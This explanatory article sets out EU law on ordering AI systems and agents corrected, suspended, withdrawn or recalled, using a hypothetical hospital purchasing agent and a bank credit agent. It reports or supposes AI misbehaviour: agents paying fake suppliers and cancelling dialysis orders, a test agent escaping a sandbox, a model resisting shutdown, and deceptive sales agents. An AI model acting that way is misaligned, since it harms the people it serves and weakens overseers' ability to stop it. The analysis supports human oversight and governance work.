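# Statutory powers to order AI systems suspended or withdrawn

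## What it means to suspend, withdraw or recall an AI system

The European Union's AI Act lets public authorities order an artificial intelligence (AI) system off the market or out of use. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, instead requires developers to report certain dangerous incidents to the state. Governments have also halted AI services using powers meant for other purposes, such as data protection. These laws differ in who has to act and what stops.

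An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using other software, with little human supervision. Suppose one is doing damage now and an official wants it stopped. Whom can the official give orders to, and what can those orders require?

In the EU, an official can order a company to correct an AI system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The order has to go to a company, public body or person because software has no legal duties and cannot obey an order. Deciding who should receive it is difficult because a single agent usually depends on several companies, each of which controls a different part of it.

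### One agent, three organisations

In a hypothetical case, a model company trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build a purchasing agent, which it sells under its own brand. The agent reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payment. A hospital group subscribes and connects the agent to its accounts, email and bank. Later, the agent starts cancelling standing orders for dialysis supplies and paying a supplier that does not exist.

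The case is invented, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places invoice checking and payment among the most common uses of agents. Real buying agents have also gone wrong, so far on a small scale. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost. A later version, installed at the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Both versions did part of the job well, so an inspector who saw such an agent on a good day could mistake it for a working product.

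The AI Act sorts the organisations behind an agent by role, using the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, as amended in 2026. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its physical or virtual surroundings. The purchasing agent meets this definition. The language model underneath it is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different systems. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on someone else's model, the law therefore has two things to regulate, possibly with a different company answerable for each.

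A provider is whoever develops a system or a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The model company is therefore the provider of the model, and the software firm is the provider of the agent. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The hospital group is the deployer here. If it had built the agent itself, it would be both provider and deployer.

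| Role under the AI Act | In the example | What it could shut off |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the general-purpose model | Model company | The software firm's access to the model, and with it the agent at every customer |
| Provider of the AI system | Software firm | The whole product, or one customer's account |
| Deployer | Hospital group | Its own use of the agent, including the agent's access to bank and suppliers |

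The Act also uses the umbrella term "operator" for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few others. The main ordering power, in the European Commission's *Article 79*, applies to "the relevant operator", so an official could address an order to the software firm or the hospital group. The model company, in its role as provider of the model, answers to a different supervisor. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national authorities enforce the rules for AI systems, while the AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforces those for general-purpose models.

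The official wants to stop one running copy of the agent, called an agent instance, but none of these terms names it. The software firm may be running thousands of instances, each with its own task, credentials and memory, and only the one at a single hospital is cancelling orders. Article 3 defines neither "agent" nor "instance". In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission acknowledges that "AI agent" has no legal definition, but considers the definitions of AI system and general-purpose model enough to cover agents. That brings the purchasing agent under the Act, though it leaves open whether an order can single out one instance.

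### Rules before the sale, checks after it

The power to withdraw or recall comes from EU product safety law. Before a product such as a toy or a machine goes on sale, its manufacturer must make sure it meets requirements that legislators have set for the whole Union. European standards bodies translate those requirements into technical standards, and a product that follows the standards is presumed to comply. Once products are on sale, national market surveillance authorities check them and act against any that are dangerous or break the rules.

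The European Union's Market Surveillance Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), sets out the powers those authorities must have. They can demand technical documents and access to embedded software, and inspect premises unannounced. They can buy samples under a cover identity and take them apart. They choose what to check according to risk, drawing on complaints, press reports and a company's past record.

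When an authority finds a problem, it must first require the company to take "appropriate and proportionate corrective action" within a set period. This can mean anything from fixing the product or adding a warning to recalling it immediately. The authority itself has the product taken off the market only if the company fails to act or the danger persists. This order is practical because the manufacturer knows how the product works and where it went. It also adds a delay to the ordinary procedure, although the Regulation has separate rules for serious risks.

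Smuha (2025) calls the EU's AI Act "a product safety legislation at heart" in her introduction to it, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, and gives two motives. Existing law did not sufficiently cover some of the harm that AI could do to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and the EU feared that member states would write their own AI rules and split the single market. Product safety law addresses both problems because it sets one standard of safety and lets anything that meets it circulate freely. It was also convenient because it already governed cars, toys and medical devices, which contain some of the AI that the legislators wanted to regulate.

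The second motive has shaped the power to stop a system. The Act's opening recital bars member states from restricting AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. A national order against the purchasing agent is therefore an exception to free movement as well as a safety measure. If the problem reaches beyond one country, the authority has to inform the Commission and the other member states, which can object to its restrictions.

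The Act relies heavily on checks made after a system goes on the market. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it does not require a regulator's approval before then. Providers mostly assess their own systems, and outside assessment is compulsory only in limited circumstances. As a result, public officials will not look closely at many systems until they suspect that something is wrong.

Researchers disagree less about whether the Act covers agents than about whether the model suits them. Nannini and colleagues argue that the definition of an AI system, which refers to "varying levels of autonomy", captures agents directly, and that legislators deliberately kept it technology-neutral. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents fall within the Act, but object that product rules treat risk as a property of the thing sold, whereas an agent's risk depends on the tools and permissions its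 user gives it. If a batch of toys has loose battery covers, every toy in it is dangerous. The purchasing agent, however, may be harmless at nine customers and harmful at a tenth that let it pay without a second signature. An official would then find it harder to show that the product is at fault, and an order against the product would also take it away from the nine customers who had no trouble with it.

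### Withdrawal, recall and suspension

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal as a measure meant to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It protects customers who do not have the system yet. If the official orders only a withdrawal of the purchasing agent, the software firm must stop offering it, but the hospital's copy can keep cancelling orders.

The line between withdrawal and recall is less clear for software that a firm runs on its own servers than for toys. One could argue that the firm supplies the agent anew each day of a subscription, so a withdrawal would also cut off existing customers. The Act's separate definition of recall weighs against that reading, because it covers systems that deployers already have.

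Under the Act, recall is any measure aimed at returning such a system to its provider or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it. The second half makes the definition useful for online systems, because a hospital that uses an agent over the internet has nothing to send back. The Market Surveillance Regulation, written with physical goods in mind, defines recall only as getting the product back from the end user. A draft of the AI Act reproduced by Digital Policy Alert also limited recall to return to the provider, and the adopted text added taking out of service and disabling. The Market Surveillance Regulation already listed "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable" among the corrective actions that an authority may require, but separately from recall, whereas the AI Act makes disabling a form of recall. An official who orders a "recall" of the purchasing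 agent can therefore mean that the software firm must switch it off.

The Act's definition of recall refers to systems made available to deployers, and people who use a system in their private lives are not deployers. On its wording, the definition does not cover a household's shopping agent, whereas the older Regulation's definition of an end user expressly includes consumers.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the Act in July 2026. It rewrote the definition of a "safety component" but kept the definitions of withdrawal and recall, which are identical in the older text of the European Commission's *Article 3*.

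Article 3 does not define suspension. In ordinary usage, it means a temporary halt to the use or supply of a system, with the expectation that service may resume. Suspension differs from recall in purpose and duration, but the two are often technically identical. The software firm might carry out either by making the same change to the hospital's account.

### The duty, the report, the order and the switch

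Discussions of "stopping" an AI system conflate a duty to stop, a duty to report, a power to order a stop and the technical means of stopping. A country can have any one of these without the others.

A duty to stop binds a company before any official is involved. If the hospital group has such a duty, its staff must suspend the agent once they see what it is doing to the dialysis orders. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models contains a commitment of this kind. Gardhouse and colleagues describe it as requiring a provider that finds a risk unacceptable to restrict its model or refrain from deploying it. A duty to stop depends on the company's own judgement, and the company usually loses money by stopping.

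A duty to report moves information and stops nothing. The AI Act attaches one to "serious incidents", which Article 3 defines as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

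The software firm could file a flawless report while its agent kept paying the false supplier. But without a report, the official may never learn of the case unless a complaint, a whistleblower or the authority's own investigation reveals it.

The authority's power to order a stop applies to different harms from the duty to report. Article 79 concerns systems that present a risk to the health, safety or fundamental rights of persons. On that wording, missing dialysis supplies would open the procedure, but money lost to a false supplier would not, even if the loss were serious enough to report as harm to property. If the software firm ignored the order, the authority would need another way to cut the agent off. The Market Surveillance Regulation lets an authority require internet service companies to restrict access to an online interface when it has no other effective means of eliminating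 a serious risk. Gardhouse and colleagues interpret this as covering the programming interfaces through which customers use AI systems.

An order to stop an AI system can be carried out only if there is a way to stop it. For high-risk systems, the uses and products subject to the Act's full set of requirements, Article 14 calls for human overseers to be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for agents, since it assumes that overseers can follow an agent's actions in real time and that halting the agent, or reversing its actions, is technically feasible. They add that the Code of Practice does not discuss model-level emergency stops.

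In the purchasing example, halting the agent looks easy because the hospital can revoke the agent's logins in minutes, but reaching a safe state is harder. If the hospital switches the agent off while it is changing suppliers, after it has cancelled the old order but before it has placed the new one, the hospital is left with neither order. Someone has to find out what the agent was doing and finish or undo it by hand, and the bank may not be able to recover payments already made.

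## Working out which rules and which authority cover an AI agent

Before an official can order the purchasing agent stopped, someone has to work out whether the AI Act covers it, what duties the companies behind it owe, and who enforces those duties. The answers depend on whether anyone has put the agent into use in the EU, what it is meant for, how capable its underlying model is, and whether one corporate group made both the agent and the model. They also depend on the date, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties on high-risk systems.

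### In use, or still under test

The Act applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market or puts it into service there, wherever the provider is based. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Omnibus did not change most of these rules on scope. The Act also covers foreign providers and deployers when people in the EU use a system's output. An American software firm would still be covered if it ran the hospital's agent from a server in Virginia.

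A system can be in service before it has any customers, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU, as long as that use is the intended one. If the software firm uses the agent to pay the firm's own suppliers, the agent is already in service.

Article 2 excludes from the Act any research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. It also excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research. While the firm tests its agent on made-up invoices and a simulated bank, a market surveillance authority has no power over it under the Act. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Act would apply to a month's trial on the hospital's live accounts. For high-risk systems, Article 60 sets conditions for such trials, and Article 76 lets the authority suspend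 or end them.

The Act's powers to withdraw or recall a system probably do not cover an agent that breaks out of a simulated test. Suppose the software firm's test agent finds a way onto the internet and disrupts a real supplier's ordering system. The agent has probably not entered service, because nobody has supplied it to anyone or started using it for its intended purpose. The accident also fits poorly with the Act's definition of real-world testing, which is temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose to gather reliable data, though an authority could argue that the test had become a real-world one. Article 2 still requires testers to obey other applicable EU law.

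Article 2 also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Systems released under free and open-source licences are outside the Act too, unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. An open-source office agent could therefore cause the same harm as the purchasing agent without the Act applying to it. The purchasing agent is a commercial product used at a hospital, so the Act covers it.

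### Prohibited, high-risk or neither

Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. From 2 December 2026 it will also ban systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban most relevant to agents covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, which helps an official who cannot prove what the provider intended. It is less clear how an official would show that a sales agent had deceived a customer "purposefully" if the agent learned to do so by itself.

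Most of the Act's other duties apply only to high-risk systems. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU safety laws. It can also qualify if its provider intends it for one of eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice. The intended purpose is the one the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. An office agent is not high-risk merely because it could screen job applicants.

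Agents with similar designs can therefore fall into different classes. In the taxonomy by Nannini and colleagues, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. A customer service agent mainly has to meet transparency and data protection rules, unless it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. An agent that processes invoices and triggers payments, the closest match to the purchasing agent, becomes high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness. The purchasing agent falls outside Annex III because it does not assess creditworthiness.

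The hospital's dependence on dialysis supplies probably does not make the purchasing agent high-risk. The Omnibus added a rule, in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, that systems used solely for purposes such as automation or service efficiency are not safety components if those uses are unrelated to safety. The next paragraph of the same article makes an exception for systems whose failure "would endanger health and safety". A lawyer could argue that the agent fits this exception because patients suffer if dialysis supplies stop. But a safety component makes a system high-risk only when it belongs to a product that the listed safety laws cover and that needs an outside assessment, and a hospital's accounts department is not such a product.

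A provider whose system falls within an Annex III area makes the first judgement about whether it is high-risk, and can conclude that it is not because it poses no significant risk. The provider must document that assessment before release and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see its reasoning.

A customer can also change an agent's class. If the hospital group adapted the purchasing agent to decide which patients may pay in instalments, it could turn the agent into a high-risk system and become the provider of that version. Under the amended Article 25, the software firm would then have to give the hospital group technical documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The firm could avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. An official who wanted the adapted version corrected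 would have to treat the hospital group as its provider, even though the software firm understands it better.

Gardhouse and colleagues agree with Nannini and colleagues that an agent's use determines whether it is high-risk, but the two groups disagree about how well this works. Nannini and colleagues say that an agent's regulatory profile depends on where it operates, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects. They advise providers to begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt the assumptions behind such an inventory. They say the Act presumes that a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company has a distinct role. An inventory of the purchasing agent made at the time of sale could be out of date once the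 hospital connected it to another account.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Gardhouse and colleagues instead see the law as ill-suited to agents. The first view would be more useful to an official, who could cite the drift itself as a breach, but it applies only to high-risk agents, and many office agents are not high-risk. Both papers reason from legal texts, so neither can show how an authority would decide a real case.

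The Act still does not define an agent, but the Omnibus added an Annex XIV that mentions "Agentic AI". The annex lists codes for the types of system that outside assessors are qualified to check. The code that mentions agentic AI is for emerging technologies that no other code covers. Systems built on general-purpose models have their own code, and the purchasing agent seems to belong under it.

### How capable the underlying model is

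The model's capability can put extra duties on the company that made the model, but it does not change the class of the agent. Under the Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk when its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale. In the working test given by Nannini and colleagues, a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) to train it, or if the Commission has designated it. Its provider must meet the duties in Article 55 on risk assessment, security and incident reporting.

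If the purchasing agent runs on such a model, the Commission has a second company to pursue. That might help if the model were causing agents at many firms to cancel orders. But restricting the model would be a poor way to deal with one hospital's agent, because it could cut off every other product built on that model. The official may also struggle to find out whether the model or the software around it is at fault. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in information between model providers, system providers and deployers.

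### National authority or AI Office

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, but the amended Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model where the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system. The second is systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence and enforcement* dates these powers from 2 August 2026.

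The purchasing agent falls into neither category because separate companies made the model and the agent, so a national authority is responsible for it. If the model company and the software firm belonged to the same corporate group, the AI Office would be responsible for the provider, even if the agent's code and its use at the hospital were unchanged.

National authorities supervise some systems even when one company makes both the model and the system. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, mentions systems under the product laws in Annex I, systems for the administration of justice, and systems used by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The adopted text also includes the critical infrastructure systems in Annex III. According to the Omnibus, national authorities keep these systems because these areas often already have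 specialised supervisors.

Which authority is competent also depends on whom the official wants to order. The AI Office has exclusive power over the provider, but over a deployer only if the deployer is the provider or part of the same group. If the model company sold its own purchasing agent directly to the hospital, the AI Office would supervise the company and a national authority would supervise the hospital. The national authority could deal with a problem caused by the permissions the hospital gave the agent, but it would have to ask the AI Office to act on one caused by the agent's design.

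That request must name the company, describe the facts and give sufficient reasons to suspect that it has broken the Act. The AI Office then has up to four months just to say whether it will use its powers. It can act sooner and on its own initiative, but the Act does not require it to respond within days when an agent is doing damage. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that divided responsibility for agents could hinder timely intervention, and the four-month limit supports their concern.

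The Digital Services Act also applies when an agent is part of a very large platform. Under the Omnibus, assessment of the system starts with the risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits that law requires of the platform. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. An official dealing with a shopping agent in a large marketplace may be able to get evidence quickly from the existing audit, if it covered the agent.

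### Which provisions apply now

The Act's provisions take effect in stages. Eurlexa's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists the original dates, which ran from February 2025 to August 2027. The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The dates for duties on general-purpose models did not change, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Steptoe.

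| Provision | Subject | Applies from | Effect in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Human oversight, including a way to halt a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Not yet binding |
| Article 20 | Provider's duty to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant high-risk system | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 | Not yet binding |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer's duty to monitor a high-risk system and suspend its use | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 | Not yet binding |
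| Article 55 | Extra duties for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Binding; models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 |
| Article 73 | Reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | In force, but waiting for the high-risk rules |
| Article 75 | Division of work between national authorities and the AI Office | 2 August 2026 | In use |
| Article 79 | National action against systems that present a risk | 2 August 2026 | Available, but with few duties to enforce |
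| Article 80 | Checks on systems that providers have classed as not high-risk | 2 August 2026 | In force, but waiting for the high-risk rules |
| Article 81 | Commission review of disputed national measures | 2 August 2026 | Available |
| Article 82 | Compliant high-risk systems that still present a risk | 2 August 2026 | In force, but waiting for the high-risk rules |
| Article 83 | Formal defects, such as a missing CE marking | 2 August 2026 | In force, but largely waiting for the high-risk rules |
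| Article 93 | Commission's power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | 2 August 2026 | Available |

Several provisions in the table are in force but have nothing to apply to. Article 73, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, but the Omnibus postponed that article along with the duties. The natural reading is that no system is legally high-risk before 2 December 2027, so no provider yet has to report under Article 73.

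In October 2026, the Act does not require the provider of a hiring agent to build in a stop button or to recall the agent if it breaks the high-risk rules. It also does not require an employer using the agent to suspend it when it presents a risk. The delay does not affect the purchasing agent, because that agent would not be high-risk in any case.

Some high-risk systems will escape these duties even after the new dates. Under Article 111, the rules cover a system already on the market when they begin to apply only if its design later changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, a company that lawfully sells even one unit of a hiring agent before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

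This exemption suits a machine better than an agent, which its provider may update every few weeks. Replacing the underlying model looks like a significant change in design, but rewording an instruction may not be one, and the amended article does not define which changes are significant. Its wording is also broad, exempting operators of older high-risk systems from "this Regulation" apart from the prohibitions. Read literally, that would shield those systems from Article 79 orders too. But the Omnibus's explanation covers only additional obligations, requirements and certification, which suggests that legislators intended a narrower exemption.

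### A harmful agent that breaks no rule

Under Article 79, an authority can order corrective action, withdrawal or recall of an AI agent only after evaluating it and finding that it does not comply with the Act. The agent may not have to be high-risk, since the article's opening words, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refer to AI systems "presenting a risk" and not only to high-risk ones. Article 82 lets the authority act against a dangerous system that does comply, but only if it is high-risk.

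A general office agent can fall outside both articles. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply to it, so if it respects the prohibitions and the transparency rules, it may comply fully and still cause serious harm. Until December 2027, the same applies to hiring agents and other future high-risk systems.

The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding, suggest that this was a choice. A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu calls for "adequate and timely enforcement" against AI systems that present a risk. It then applies the procedure to high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that breach the transparency rules, and a compliant office agent does not fall into any of these categories.

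An authority could use the Market Surveillance Regulation, the general law on product checks, which also applies to AI systems under the Act. Its Article 16 requires authorities to act against a product that is liable to compromise the health or safety of its users, even if it breaks no specific rule. Article 19 fits better here because the dialysis patients do not use the hospital's purchasing software. It requires authorities to have products that present a serious risk withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would remove the danger, and the danger need not be to users.

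The Market Surveillance Regulation does not apply where a more specific law has its own provisions with the same objective, and the software firm could argue that Articles 79 and 82 of the AI Act are such provisions. The authority could answer that the AI Act has no provision for a compliant system that is not high-risk, so the general law still applies. With patients about to miss dialysis, the authority's answer seems stronger, but an official would be relying on a contestable reading in an emergency.

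The General Product Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/988, is the other law that might apply. It requires consumer products to be safe even where no specialised law covers them, and Article 2 of the AI Act leaves other product safety rules intact. A recital of the Act calls the Regulation a "safety net" for AI systems related to products that are not high-risk. The Regulation covers products that are intended for consumers or that consumers are likely to use. It might cover an office assistant that anyone can subscribe to, but it would not cover a purchasing agent sold only to hospitals.

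Even for consumers, the Regulation has gaps in its protection. It defines a product as an "item" and does not mention software, so a provider could dispute whether an online agent counts as a product. Its protection is also limited to health and safety, which would not help a customer whose agent had emptied a bank account or deleted years of files.

Whether an authority can act against the purchasing agent under these product safety laws depends on the harm. It has an arguable case under the Market Surveillance Regulation for acting over the dialysis supplies. The laws give it no comparable ground for acting over the payments to a false supplier, however large those payments become.

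The official might still look for a breach of the AI Act. If the agent emails suppliers' staff without making clear that it is an AI system, its provider may have broken the transparency rules in Article 50, and Article 79 would then allow corrective action. But the software firm could fix the breach by adding a disclosure to the agent's emails, and the agent could keep cancelling orders.

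## When the deployer or provider must stop a system without being ordered to

An official may not need to order a system stopped if the company using it already has a legal duty to stop it. The AI Act puts such duties on the deployers and providers of high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. These duties would not require the hospital to switch off the purchasing agent, because the agent is not high-risk.

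### The deployer's duty to suspend

Article 26(5), set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the deployer to monitor a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. An overseer who needs a director's permission to switch the system off probably lacks that authority.

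Because the monitoring is tied to the instructions, deployers will mostly look for dangers the provider foresaw. An employer whose hiring agent came with instructions to check for crashes could follow them and never notice that the agent had stopped shortlisting older candidates. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that duties based on provider disclosure do not adequately address how responsibility for agents is spread across many companies.

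The deployer must suspend use when it has "reason to consider" that using the system according to the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act does not define "reason to consider", but the threshold looks low. The word "may" means that the duty can apply before anyone is harmed. "Reason" suggests that the test depends on the evidence the deployer has, whatever it concludes from that evidence. A manager who reads ten credible complaints and dismisses them probably still has reason to consider a risk. One odd result may not be enough, and authorities and courts will have to decide how much evidence is required.

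Read literally, the duty does not cover a danger that arises only because the deployer ignored the instructions. Article 26(1) separately requires deployers to follow the instructions, so the deployer would have to end the misuse, though it might not have to tell anyone about the misuse.

A deployer with reason to think a system may present a risk must inform the market surveillance authority and either the provider or the distributor "without undue delay", and must suspend use of the system. The article does not say whom to inform first. It applies "without undue delay" only to the duty to inform and sets no deadline for the suspension. The sensible reading is that the deployer must stop using the system at least as quickly as it reports the risk, because it would be odd to require a prompt report about a system that could keep running.

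Under a separate rule, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the deployer instead. The serious-incident rule does not mention suspension, but an incident that injures someone will usually also give the deployer reason to think the system may present a risk, and it must then suspend use on that ground. Serious incidents also include harm to property and the environment. If a high-risk system damaged property without endangering anyone's health, safety or rights, the deployer would have to report the incident but could keep using the system. By contrast, *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes Vietnam's AI law as requiring developers and providers to respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling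 the system.

### How a suspension ends

Article 26(5) does not state how long a suspension lasts, what evidence is needed to end it, or who decides. An employer could suspend its hiring agent on Friday, hear from the provider on Monday that an update has fixed the problem, and resume using the agent on Tuesday without asking the authority. Arguably, the duty lasts as long as the reason for it, so the employer would need evidence that the risk has gone. Much of that evidence would come from the provider, which has a commercial interest in the employer resuming use.

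This gap also exists outside the EU. Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None fully specified what to preserve after a stop or when operation may resume.

Article 26 also has no rule for tasks in progress. Suppose the hiring agent has rejected 60 applicants, invited five to interview and not yet ranked the rest. The employer has to decide whether the invitations stand and whether a person should review the 60 rejections. Letting the agent finish the ranking would continue the use that the employer is supposed to have suspended. The employer must keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, and these may help it reconstruct what the agent did. But the article does not expressly require it to preserve the agent's memory, and an employer that deleted the agent in a hurry could lose the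 best evidence of what went wrong.

It is also unclear whether the employer can suspend only part of the system. It might want to turn off automatic rejections but keep using the agent to schedule interviews. That would remove the danger if scheduling did not contribute to it, but the article refers to suspending "the use of that system", which on a strict reading means all of it.

### The provider's duty and the stop button

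If a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, "as appropriate". The provider chooses among these measures itself, at least until an authority disagrees. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. This matters because a customer that finds a fault may not know who else uses the product.

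The deployer's duty depends on risk, whereas the provider's duty to act on the system depends on non-compliance. When a provider learns that its system presents a risk, it must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported it, and inform the authorities. Article 20 seems to be written on the assumption that the investigation will find a breach, since the provider has to describe "the nature of the non-compliance". If the investigation finds none, the article does not oblige the provider to withdraw or disable anything. The deployer that reported the risk would still have to keep its own copy switched off while other customers continued to use theirs.

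Distributors have a similar duty under Article 24 of the Act (Osborne Clarke's copy). A distributor that has reason to think a system it sold breaks the high-risk requirements must correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure that the provider or another responsible company does.

Both the deployer and the provider need a practical way to stop the system. The stop button in the European Commission's *Article 14* can take another form and can sit outside the product. The provider can build the control into the system where technically feasible, or specify a measure for the deployer to put in place, such as a separate account that lets staff cut the agent's access to the bank. The provider's duty to enable overseers to stop the system applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider could argue that some systems don't need a full stop.

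Revoking an agent's logins does not guarantee a safe halt, because the agent may have scheduled jobs on the provider's servers or passed work to another company's agent, and the deployer's logins may control neither. The deployer therefore depends on the provider to design and explain a safe way to stop the agent. The provider may not learn of the danger until a deployer reports it, and may need the model company to end a session that it cannot end itself. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, capabilities and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. That contract would be the natural place to specify who shuts down an agent in an emergency, including outside working hours.

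Some evidence suggests that the means of stopping agents are often missing. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and personally resolved their disagreements over agentic systems. In 35 incidents, nobody stopped an agentic system because the technical means (30 incidents) or the legal authority (five) was missing. Only six of those 30 incidents involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots. Perez also warns that the judgements about autonomy were among the least reliable in the study. The figures are weak evidence about office agents, but they suggest that a legal duty to suspend a system will sometimes fall on someone who has no good way to do it.

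### Restricting the model underneath

A fault in the underlying model may appear in many agents at once. Under Measure 4.2 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025), signatories commit to developing, supplying or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or foreseeably soon will not be, the provider must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. A restriction can be as mild as a change to the licence. Providers that do not sign may show compliance with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code supports duties that already apply, unlike those in Articles 14, 20 and 26.

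The signatory also sets the criteria it must meet. For each systemic risk, it normally defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and it must allow a safety margin. Perez points out that the signatory itself decides whether a risk is acceptable. The Code makes that decision easier to check, because the signatory must give the AI Office its reasons for going ahead and describe the foreseeable conditions in which those reasons would no longer hold. If those conditions arise and the signatory carries on, the AI Office can cite the signatory's own report against it.

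Unlike Article 26(5), Measure 4.2 includes a procedure for starting again, which requires the provider to add safeguards and reassess the risks first. The Code also lists people's loss of the ability to shut down a model as a systemic risk, so a provider could have a reason to withdraw a model that resisted being switched off. One deployer's misbehaving agent is unlikely to meet the test, however much it harms that deployer's customers.

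### A bank's credit agent turns down women

Suppose that in March 2028 a bank uses a credit agent made by a software firm. The agent is high-risk because it assesses creditworthiness. It handles 400 loan applications a day, half of them from women, and approves 60% of applicants of either sex. After an update, it approves only 35% of women with similar finances, so it refuses about 50 more women a day.

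The employee overseeing the agent may not notice, because each refusal comes with a plausible reason and the pattern appears only when someone compares approval rates. An analyst might do that, or the bank might hear from the women, since it has to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. Banks that follow the internal governance rules in EU financial services law are treated as having met the monitoring duty in Article 26(5). As worded, this concession does not excuse them from suspending the agent or informing anyone.

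Once the analyst emails the figures to a manager, the bank has reason to consider that the agent may put the fundamental right to non-discrimination at risk. The bank must suspend the agent, which in practice means sending applications to loan officers, and inform the market surveillance authority and either the software firm or its distributor. If the refusals breach EU discrimination law, they may also be a serious incident, in which case the bank must inform the software firm first. It can satisfy both rules by immediately calling the firm and then the authority.

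Before first using a credit-scoring system, a bank must assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe what the bank will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The software firm must investigate with the bank. If the firm has reason to think the update made the agent non-compliant, it must immediately correct or disable the agent and warn the other banks that use it. Restoring the previous version might be enough. If the bank had put its own brand on the agent, the bank could count as the provider and have to make the correction, unless its contract with the firm allocated the duties differently.

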